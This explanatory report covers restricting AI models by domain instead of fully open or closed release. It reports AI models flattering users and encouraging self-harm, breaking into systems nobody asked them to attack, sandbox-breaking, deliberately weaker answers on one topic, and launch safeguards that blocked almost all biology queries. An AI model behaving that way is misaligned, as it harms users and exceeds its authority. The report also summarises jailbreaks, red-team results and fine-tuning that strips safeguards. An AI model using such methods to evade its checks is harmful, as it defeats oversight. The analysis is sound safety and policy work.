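# Restricting AI models by domain instead of releasing them fully open or fully closed

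## The options between closed and open release

The developer of an AI model can keep it inside the company or publish its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model answers. Once the weights are published, anyone with suitable computers can run, copy and alter the model. Many arrangements lie between these two. In one of them, the developer offers the model to the general public with domain-specific restrictions. These limit what the model will do, or for whom, in a few fields with dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate work and serious harm. The fields are mostly biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

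Questions about virology make up a small part of what people ask a chatbot, so if a developer can isolate the dangerous ones, it doesn't have to withhold the whole model from everyone else. The form of the release considerably affects whether the developer can isolate those questions and whether the restriction lasts.

### What a release consists of

Developers can release or withhold other materials besides the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts what they can release into three overlapping groups: the model itself, meaning the weights or at least the ability to query it; material that helps outsiders assess its risks, such as training data and evaluation results; and material that helps them reproduce it, such as the training code and its settings.

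Most people have only hosted access, which means the model runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud platform. They send it queries through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests, but they don't receive the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer gives out the weights. Many people call such models open source, though Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of them come without the training data or the training pipeline. This hardly matters for misuse, because a person who has the weights can run or change the model without either.

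A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded more than three million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have removed the files from the hosting sites, but every existing copy would have kept working. OpenAI acknowledged this when it published the model, warning that determined attackers could retrain it for harm and that the company would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

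Monitoring fails for the same reason. A downloaded copy runs on someone else's machine and sends the developer no record of its use, so the developer cannot see who uses it, notice a pattern of abuse or close an account.

### Six levels, and a complication

Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a platform for publishing models and datasets, proposed her gradient because the "open versus closed" debate had left out most of what developers were doing. She based its six levels on systems released between 2018 and 2022.

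| Level | What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Simple queries through an app | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
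| Fully open | Every component, training data included | BigScience's BLOOM |

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Further down the table, outside researchers can examine more of the model, but the developer has less control over it. Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can add to the hosted, API and downloadable levels. Gating works best when the model runs on a server, where the developer can withdraw access. Gated downloads leak because researchers share the files with colleagues.

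The second level, staged release, fits the list awkwardly because it is a timetable, and a staged release has to end up at one of the other levels. GPT-2, which was released in stages, is downloadable today. The levels also describe the system as a whole, so a hosted model that answers every question is at the same level as one that answers everything except questions about enhancing pathogens.

A model can be available without being usable. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides practical access into resourcing (hardware and running costs), technical usability (interfaces, APIs and the skill a user needs) and utility (for instance, whether the model handles the user's language). Its example of a barrier is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone could download the weights, but loading them at reduced numerical precision took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which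 cost about $200,000 before servers. At the original precision, the processors alone cost about $300,000. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) gives the opposite case, a closed model that anyone can use. The man who blew up a Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT, which requires only typing, to work on his plan.

Publishing a model's weights does not make it usable by everyone at once, and a hosted model with a text box may reach a greater number of dangerous people than a very large open one. It is unclear how much this reduces the risk, since renting processors costs far less than buying them and smaller models run on a personal computer. Tse and colleagues accept that the cost of running and retraining the largest models confines the risk mostly to well-resourced actors, but note that one such actor can remove a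 model's safeguards and pass the altered copy to everyone else.

### GPT-2, released in four steps

The best-documented attempt at a middle course is still OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* and said it would not release the full version for fear of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It published a much smaller version with the code for generating text from it, and withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger models.

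Over the next nine months, OpenAI released the larger versions in order of size. The February version had 124 million parameters (individual weights). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the release of the full model, with 1.5 billion, to 5 November. OpenAI first announced the three smaller models as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

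OpenAI wanted time between releases to study what each model could do, let others discuss the consequences, and see what happened after one release before deciding on the next. Four outside partners received the larger models early. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the output, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. The partners signed non-commercial agreements or worked through a secure interface. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the process, reports that each agreement took long negotiation.

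The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of generated news text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small last increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. Other results were less reassuring. The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies and obtained usable synthetic propaganda for each. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would need something like 99.9% or better in real use.

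By November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of actual misuse. It had found people discussing spam and phishing, but no sign that they had built anything. This finding is limited because, as Solaiman and colleagues said at the time, they were watching public forums, where unskilled people talk, and could see little of what criminal groups or governments were doing. They did know that several governments had experimented with the model.

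The delay also didn't prevent others from developing the same capability. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model. OpenAI had expected this. One of its stated reasons for releasing the 355-million-parameter version in May was that many actors could already train a system as good. This was an early appeal to marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and public information already allow. Although others had released larger models since August, OpenAI finished the sequence in November, partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

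Researchers disagreed from the start about OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some saw it as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, did not say whether OpenAI was right to do so, but objected that it had hinted at dangers without backing them up. A developer that chooses which partners get early access can also drop any that publish unflattering findings, so *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral board choose them instead.

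OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, and it is hard to see how it could have restricted the model by domain instead. The feared misuse was generating fluent text in bulk, which was also the model's purpose. No subject could have been removed that would have prevented fake news but still allowed writing assistants. The smaller models were worse at every task, harmful or not. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that nobody could eliminate the potential for misuse without giving up some of the flexibility that made such a model useful.

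### Four ways to vary a release

A release can vary by component, by user, by time and by domain, and developers combine these freely.

Developers can choose which components of a model to release. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, published its GPT-Neo models together with the Pile, the dataset used to train them. Most developers of downloadable models keep their training data private.

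Access for GPT-2's four partners varied by user. An access tier is a defined set of users with a defined set of permitted capabilities. Under trusted access, the developer verifies people's identity or profession and then gives them capabilities that it refuses to the public.

A staged release widens access to a model in steps, with a review between them. It depends on the developer keeping control of the weights until the last step. In 2022, Stability AI began with a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

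In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) restricted a language model by domain through data filtering. They removed material related to biological threats from its training data, so that it would learn little about that subject but otherwise be an ordinary open-weight model. Data filtering affects the weights themselves, while most other domain restrictions act on the service around them.

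### The safeguards on a hosted model, and what publication does to them

A hosted model usually has three layers of protection. The innermost is trained refusal. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with the desired responses, so that it tends to decline similar requests.

Safety classifiers are separate systems that screen the request, the answer or the model's internal activity while it works. A classifier can block the exchange or trigger a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request. Because the classifier is separate, the developer can tune it to one domain and adjust it without retraining the main model. Its typical fault is the false positive, in which it stops or redirects a legitimate request, such as a vaccine researcher's question that resembles one a weapon-maker would ask.

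The outermost layer is account monitoring. The provider ties requests to an account, sometimes after checking the customer's identity, looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and can suspend the user. This catches misuse that the other layers are likely to miss. If someone splits a dangerous project into twenty harmless-looking questions, each may get past a classifier, but the provider can see all twenty in the account's history.

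None of these safeguards is fully reliable. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by a group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, put sophisticated attackers' success rate at around half when they had ten attempts, even after a year of improvements to safeguards. On a hosted service, though, the developer can still see some of those attempts and respond to them.

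Once the weights are public, the developer has no accounts to monitor. It can publish its classifiers next to the model, and some honest users will run them, but others will leave them out. Only trained refusal is part of the weights, and it is shallow. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning seldom changes what a model can do. It tends to add a thin "wrapper" over abilities that are still there, and a little more fine-tuning brings them back. According to the same 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), attackers need fewer than 100 examples to reverse even training designed to resist tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users will lack the skill or motive to do so, and that the concern is with the determined few. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models fine-tuned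 specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can also weaken refusals by accident.

Publishing a model's weights severely weakens domain restrictions. A developer that relies on classifiers and verified accounts to stop a hosted model from helping with biological weapons loses both safeguards when it publishes the weights. The model's trained refusals remain, but a competent engineer can remove them. Data filtering holds up better because the model has learned less dangerous knowledge that fine-tuning could restore. Casper and colleagues still expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so their practical aim is to make this costly.

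### Why biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

Developers single out these fields partly because the possible harm is so large and partly because of their own test results. Casper and colleagues note that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported in 2025 that their models were approaching critical risk thresholds. These fields also have recognisable vocabularies and a limited number of professional users, which makes them easier to target with a classifier or a data filter. Tse and colleagues, in a joint framework from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, also discuss red lines for large-scale manipulation and for loss of control over AI systems. They treat those dangers as equally important, but neither corresponds to a subject that a developer could block, and the same was true of the worry about GPT-2.

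A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. In biology and chemistry, a High model gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in making a known threat. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks to large operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can, on its own, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems. High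 models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

Anthropic draws a similar line between known and new weapons. Its CB-1 threshold (CB stands for chemical and biological) concerns significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns helping more capable groups with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Neither threshold covers cybersecurity.

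Grouping the three fields together hides how much they differ. Harm to computer systems is often the quickest to repair because a software maker can write a patch in days and a company can restore its machines from backups, although many owners install patches late and nobody can recover stolen secrets. A chemical attack permanently injures people, but the substance does not reproduce, and the damage stays mostly near the place of release. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. COVID-19 vaccine development was exceptionally fast, but about eleven months still passed between publication of the virus's genome and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine in a Western country.

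The fields also differ in how much defenders need the dangerous capability themselves. In cybersecurity they need nearly all of it, because someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it, and a working exploit is the usual proof that the flaw is serious. Casper and colleagues say offensive and defensive hacking abilities are so intertwined that data filtering may be unable to separate them. Tse and colleagues list as one benefit of open weights that defenders can run a model on their own infrastructure while they respond to an attack. People who develop vaccines and diagnostics need a great deal of virology, but few of them need instructions for making a virus more transmissible. Defenders in chemistry probably need even less of the most dangerous knowledge, since a toxicologist has to know what a nerve agent does to the body but seldom how to produce one.

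Domains also differ in the physical steps an attack requires. An attack on software may need only a computer and a connection, and an AI system that can use both can carry out the attack itself. A chemical weapon requires precursors, many of them under international control, as well as equipment and a means of dispersal. A biological weapon requires a source of the agent, production, delivery and laboratory skill that people mostly learn by doing. A model cannot do the physical work, but it may supply some of the skill, which is why developers test for it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's tests of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, on which gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model of the time.

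On these three points, a blanket refusal to the public is easiest to defend in biology, where the harm is hardest to undo and relatively few people lose a tool they need. In cybersecurity, the same refusal would block the people who repair the flaws, and an attacker who gets the capability elsewhere has no laboratory step to slow them down. It is therefore important to know who is asking, which a developer can find out only while the model stays on a server.

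## Claude Mythos: from a few dozen organisations to general release with restricted domains

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, restricted one line of models by user before it restricted them by domain. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with restrictions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It reserved a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, for vetted users. It relaxed some of the restrictions in September, with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and again in November, with version 5.2.

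### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose hacking ability comes from its skill with code. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* explained that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find the flaws in it. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, or flaws unknown to the software's makers, according to the same source. Mythos could also write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that it took 31 minutes to write one for a publicly known vulnerability in the core of Windows.

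Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* puts the initial total at nearly 50. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The listed price was $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. In June the company invited about 150 more organisations, bringing the programme to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries.

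Some security professionals thought this was still too narrow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) quotes Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks as saying that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". He has a point about software that none of the partners maintain, such as a hospital's own booking system. But the programme's benefits extend beyond its partners, because when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, the update protects a very large number of people who never had access to the model.

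The limited release was harder on people with no interest in security. Anthropic had withheld the whole model because of what it could do in security, so a company that wanted it for financial analysis went without it.

### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model with different safeguards, and both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

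Outside accounts disagree about which restricted uses Mythos 5 allows. Axios described it as a model for cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, while Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also listed approved biology researchers among its users. Both descriptions have a basis in Anthropic's launch announcement, which used the name Mythos 5 for two sets of permissions. Glasswing partners received the model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. A small number of life scientists would soon receive it with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cybersecurity safeguards still in place. Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic called the biologists' version "Fable 5" with some safeguards removed, which probably added to the confusion.

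| Users, as announced in June 2026 | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General public (Fable 5) | On | On |
| Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | Lifted | On |
| Selected life scientists (planned) | On | Lifted |

Anthropic kept the two permissions separate in later versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 confirms that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Life scientists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which leaves all the other safeguards on, and security professionals apply through the Cyber Verification Program. At first the cyber programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models, but on 6 October Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 and divided the programme into three access tiers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists both programmes as routes to the November version.

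Anthropic can grant each permission separately because the permissions change the safeguards around the model and not its weights. It can relax the cybersecurity classifier for one customer and the biology classifier for another.

Access tiers are often cumulative, with each tier including everything in the tiers below. This works within one field, where customers need different amounts of the same capability, but it works badly across cybersecurity and biology. Someone who tests bank networks has no special need to design viruses, and a check on their employer doesn't show whether they are trained to handle pathogens. If Anthropic put biology above cybersecurity in a single set of tiers, every approved virologist would also receive a tool for breaking into computers. Separate permissions also limit the damage from a stolen account, since the thief gets only the capabilities the account's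 owner needed.

Anthropic also lets customers use Mythos for one defensive task without direct access to the model. Its Claude Security product, which has run on Mythos models since September, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Any business on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it without joining the Cyber Verification Program.

### What happens to a flagged request

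Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5.1 to write a working exploit for a flaw in a web server. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), screens all traffic and escalates whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines the escalated conversation. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block Fable's answer. If it blocks the answer, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead, and the programmer receives a notice of the switch.

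When Fable 5 launched, every flagged request went to Opus 4.8. Since August, flagged biology requests have gone to the newer Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. The System Card says only that this handover happens "on most interfaces". Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that in one computer-use benchmark, Fable scored zero on every task where the safeguards stepped in.

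The fallback rests on a marginal-risk argument. Opus 4.8 was already public, so an attacker whose requests all go to Opus gains nothing from the release of Fable. Anthropic found that the classifiers fired consistently across its tests and concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity. The argument fails for harmful requests that the classifiers miss, because the full model answers them.

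Anthropic's June announcement says the classifiers cover three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Distillation means training another model on Claude's answers, which lets a competitor copy some of Claude's abilities and release them without the safeguards. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* says Fable 5 also deliberately gives worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI, which is not one of the three areas.

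IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, and responds differently to each. It prohibits activities that help attackers far more than they help defenders, such as ransomware. The public version also blocks high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits, which professionals need to do to test their own systems.

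Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, so someone who used Fable to draft contracts may never have seen a fallback, while a biologist saw them constantly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later confirmed that the company had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

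### Thirty days of stored conversations

Anthropic required all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms, so that it could catch attacks spread over many requests. It also uses the data to find false positives. The company said it would not train new models on the data, would log every time an employee read it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

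This rule affected every customer, including the large majority who never triggered a classifier. Businesses that handle medical or legal records often insist on zero retention, and Anthropic acknowledged in June that the change carried "real costs" with customers. Forrester warned that safety monitoring and possible government visibility were now "adjacent concepts".

In September, Anthropic loosened the rule by letting eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was ready. Under that system, the customer stores the conversations on its own cloud infrastructure. Anthropic's automated monitoring still runs on them, but by default the customer does any human review. This should work when one employee of an honest company misuses the model. It is a weaker check when the company itself misuses the model, because the company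 would be reviewing its own conduct. Mythos models still require 30-day retention by default, although some customers in the Cyber Verification Program are exempt.

### Results of the jailbreak tests

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic expects people to keep finding narrow jailbreaks. It aims to make universal ones so slow and expensive to develop that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely.

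Before the June launch, participants in a public bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours testing Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The outside organisations Anthropic engaged did not find one either, though Anthropic reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Another partner sent Fable 5 standalone harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

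Three companies tested Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but could not get a complete working exploit from Fable alone. Its testers produced an exploit in four sessions, but they needed a second, less capable model for the critical parts. Anthropic predicts that weaker models could do about as well unaided, but this is not a test result. 10a Labs tried over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could be used as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 sensitive questions, both dual-use.

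These are strong results, but Anthropic chose the contractors and published the findings itself. The number of hours is also modest, whereas malicious users of a public model have months to work on it, and some of them could make money from it. The model's trained refusal is weaker than the whole system. Without the production safeguards or any added instructions, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful single requests across 16 policy areas, slightly less often than Fable 5 at 96.9%. Anthropic says it grades this test strictly, but a model that relied on trained refusal alone would still give at least some unwanted help in about one case in twenty.

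### The suspension in June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user of both models.

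Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company gave a fuller explanation on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

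Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. It reported that many older and weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If that is right, the Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards but did not gain access to any capability unique to Mythos-class models. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it said the Amazon technique fell within that margin.

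The government has published much less about its reasons, so most of the public record comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. A government official might reasonably have worried that a bypass found within days of launch would lead to a worse one. But Anthropic believes that no public model is immune to narrow jailbreaks, so a rule requiring a recall after any such jailbreak would probably apply to all of them.

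Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, presumably came back first because the government could approve its few users by name.

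Hosting the models let Anthropic fix and restore them within three weeks, but it also meant that a decision about one jailbreak could affect every customer. In its client guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

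### Complaints about false positives, and what version 5.1 changed

Anthropic admitted from the start that the safeguards were too broad. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, told Axios at the launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate science and security work would go to Opus 4.8. Many users complained. Anthropic argued that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed Fable for everybody by weeks or months.

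Anthropic changed the biology safeguards first. On 7 August it introduced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable could now explain a blood test, help a student with homework or assist a doctor with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, so Anthropic conceded that professional biologists could not yet rely on Fable.

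Version 5.1 brought the larger change in cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not to develop exploits for them or to search for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that software companies ship to customers. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the finished program.

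The company's own measurements support the line it drew between finding flaws and exploiting them. In its tests on open-source software with the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Blocking Fable 5.1 from this work would therefore have withheld little, since Opus 5 could already do it about as well and its public version may also search source code. The models differed much more at exploitation. Given known crashes in an old version of Firefox with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%.

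Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. In the same announcement, it also described this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the drop came from permitting a kind of work that Anthropic had previously meant to block, a change that can reduce interventions without making the classifier more accurate. Accuracy did improve in other tests, where Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less purely defensive coding than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5.

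In November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1. If the two cybersecurity figures measured the same thing, only about 16 of every 100 original interventions would remain, but this is a rough guide at best because the figures come from different mixtures of products. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

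### Falling back instead of banning

Even a good classifier will mostly flag innocent people when attackers are rare. Suppose Fable handles 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful, and the classifiers flag 50,000, including 95 of the harmful ones. These numbers are hypothetical, except that the 5% flag rate matches the upper limit Anthropic gave at launch.

| Hypothetical sessions | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
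|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 49,905 | 949,995 | 999,900 |
| All | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifiers catch 95% of the harmful sessions and leave about 95% of the harmless ones alone. Yet only 95 of the 50,000 flagged sessions are harmful, or 0.19%, so about 525 innocent users are flagged for every attacker.

If Anthropic banned everyone whose session triggered a classifier, nearly all of them would be innocent, and many would be the security staff and biologists whose work it wants to support. With a fallback, most of these innocent users get a somewhat weaker answer and carry on. The 95 attackers get the same weaker answer, which denies them what was new in Fable. Banning would stop them from trying again on the same account, but some would open another. Neither banning nor the fallback affects the five harmful sessions that the classifiers missed,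 which Anthropic has to look for in the stored conversations.

Even with better classifiers, most flagged sessions would be harmless. If the number of harmless sessions flagged fell by 85% and the classifiers still caught 95 attackers, they would flag about 7,580 sessions. Roughly 1.3% of those would be harmful, which is still far too few to justify automatic bans. This share also depends on the guess that there are 100 harmful sessions. If there were 1,000, with the same detection rate and the original 50,000 flags, the share would be 1.9%.

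Repeated flags on the same user are not independent, so simply counting them overstates the probability of harm. A virologist who triggers the biology classifier on Monday will ask similar questions on Tuesday and trigger it again. If each flag were treated as independent, a second would raise the probability of harm from 0.19% to about 3.5%, a third to about 41% and a fourth to about 93%, and by Friday an honest specialist would look like an almost certain attacker.

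The provider therefore needs evidence from outside the classifier before it closes an account. It can read the stored conversations to see whether the requests together form an attack. It can also ask specialists to verify their identity and employer, then relax the safeguard for them. This would remove many of the false positives among specialists, who are affected most, and make repeated flags from an unverified account stronger evidence of misuse.

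## OpenAI's access tiers for cybersecurity work

OpenAI let defenders apply for access, whereas Anthropic chose the first organisations that could use its strongest hacking model, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened in February 2026 with an identity check for individuals and a request form for companies. OpenAI has since added a series of models that refuse fewer requests, and two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The tiers help OpenAI judge who is asking, but they do much less to stop a model from breaking into systems nobody asked it to attack, as OpenAI's own models did in July.

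### From rerouted accounts to separate cyber models

OpenAI started the programme on 5 February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. It had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests and ran classifiers over its traffic, but expected both measures to hinder legitimate work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to patch the code or break into a system that runs it. A classifier that reads only the request can't tell which, so OpenAI decided to check the user as well.

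At first the safeguards applied to whole accounts. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers checked for suspicious activity and rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model that was less capable at hacking. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic, but acknowledged that it might affect legitimate security work and work unrelated to security. In the first days, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool notified users when they were rerouted.

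Restricting a whole account can stop an attack spread over many requests, but if OpenAI wrongly flags a developer's network scanner even once, the developer gets the weaker model for everything else too. If OpenAI judges each request separately, the same mistake affects only one answer. OpenAI planned to judge requests separately in most cases, and hoped that very few people would need to join the programme. By April it was preparing for thousands of individual members and hundreds of teams.

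On 14 April OpenAI added higher access tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence. It offered users in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a new version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer legitimate security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Anthropic still blocks similar work for ordinary users of Fable 5.1.

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI rejected the idea that it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, with automated checks where possible. In practice it has been more selective, releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Government agencies had to pass the same vetting as companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). By June, OpenAI was also weighing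 an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This criterion requires judgement and probably favours large, well-known firms.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview for people who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels on two sample requests. The first was for a working exploit to demonstrate a published flaw. GPT-5.5 with its public safeguards declined and offered detection tools instead, while the same model with Trusted Access wrote the exploit. The second was to run the exploit against a live system, which GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted.

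The second request named a target but contained no evidence that the target's owner had agreed. A model cannot reliably check this from a prompt. OpenAI therefore relies on the user's promise to test only authorised systems, and on its ability to identify anyone who breaks that promise.

OpenAI had trained the May preview mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test of skill. With the release of the full version on 22 June, the higher tier offered greater skill as well as fewer refusals. TestingCatalog described the full version as the more capable part of that day's release, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed state-of-the-art results for it on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark.

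### Blue removes the classifiers, Red changes the model

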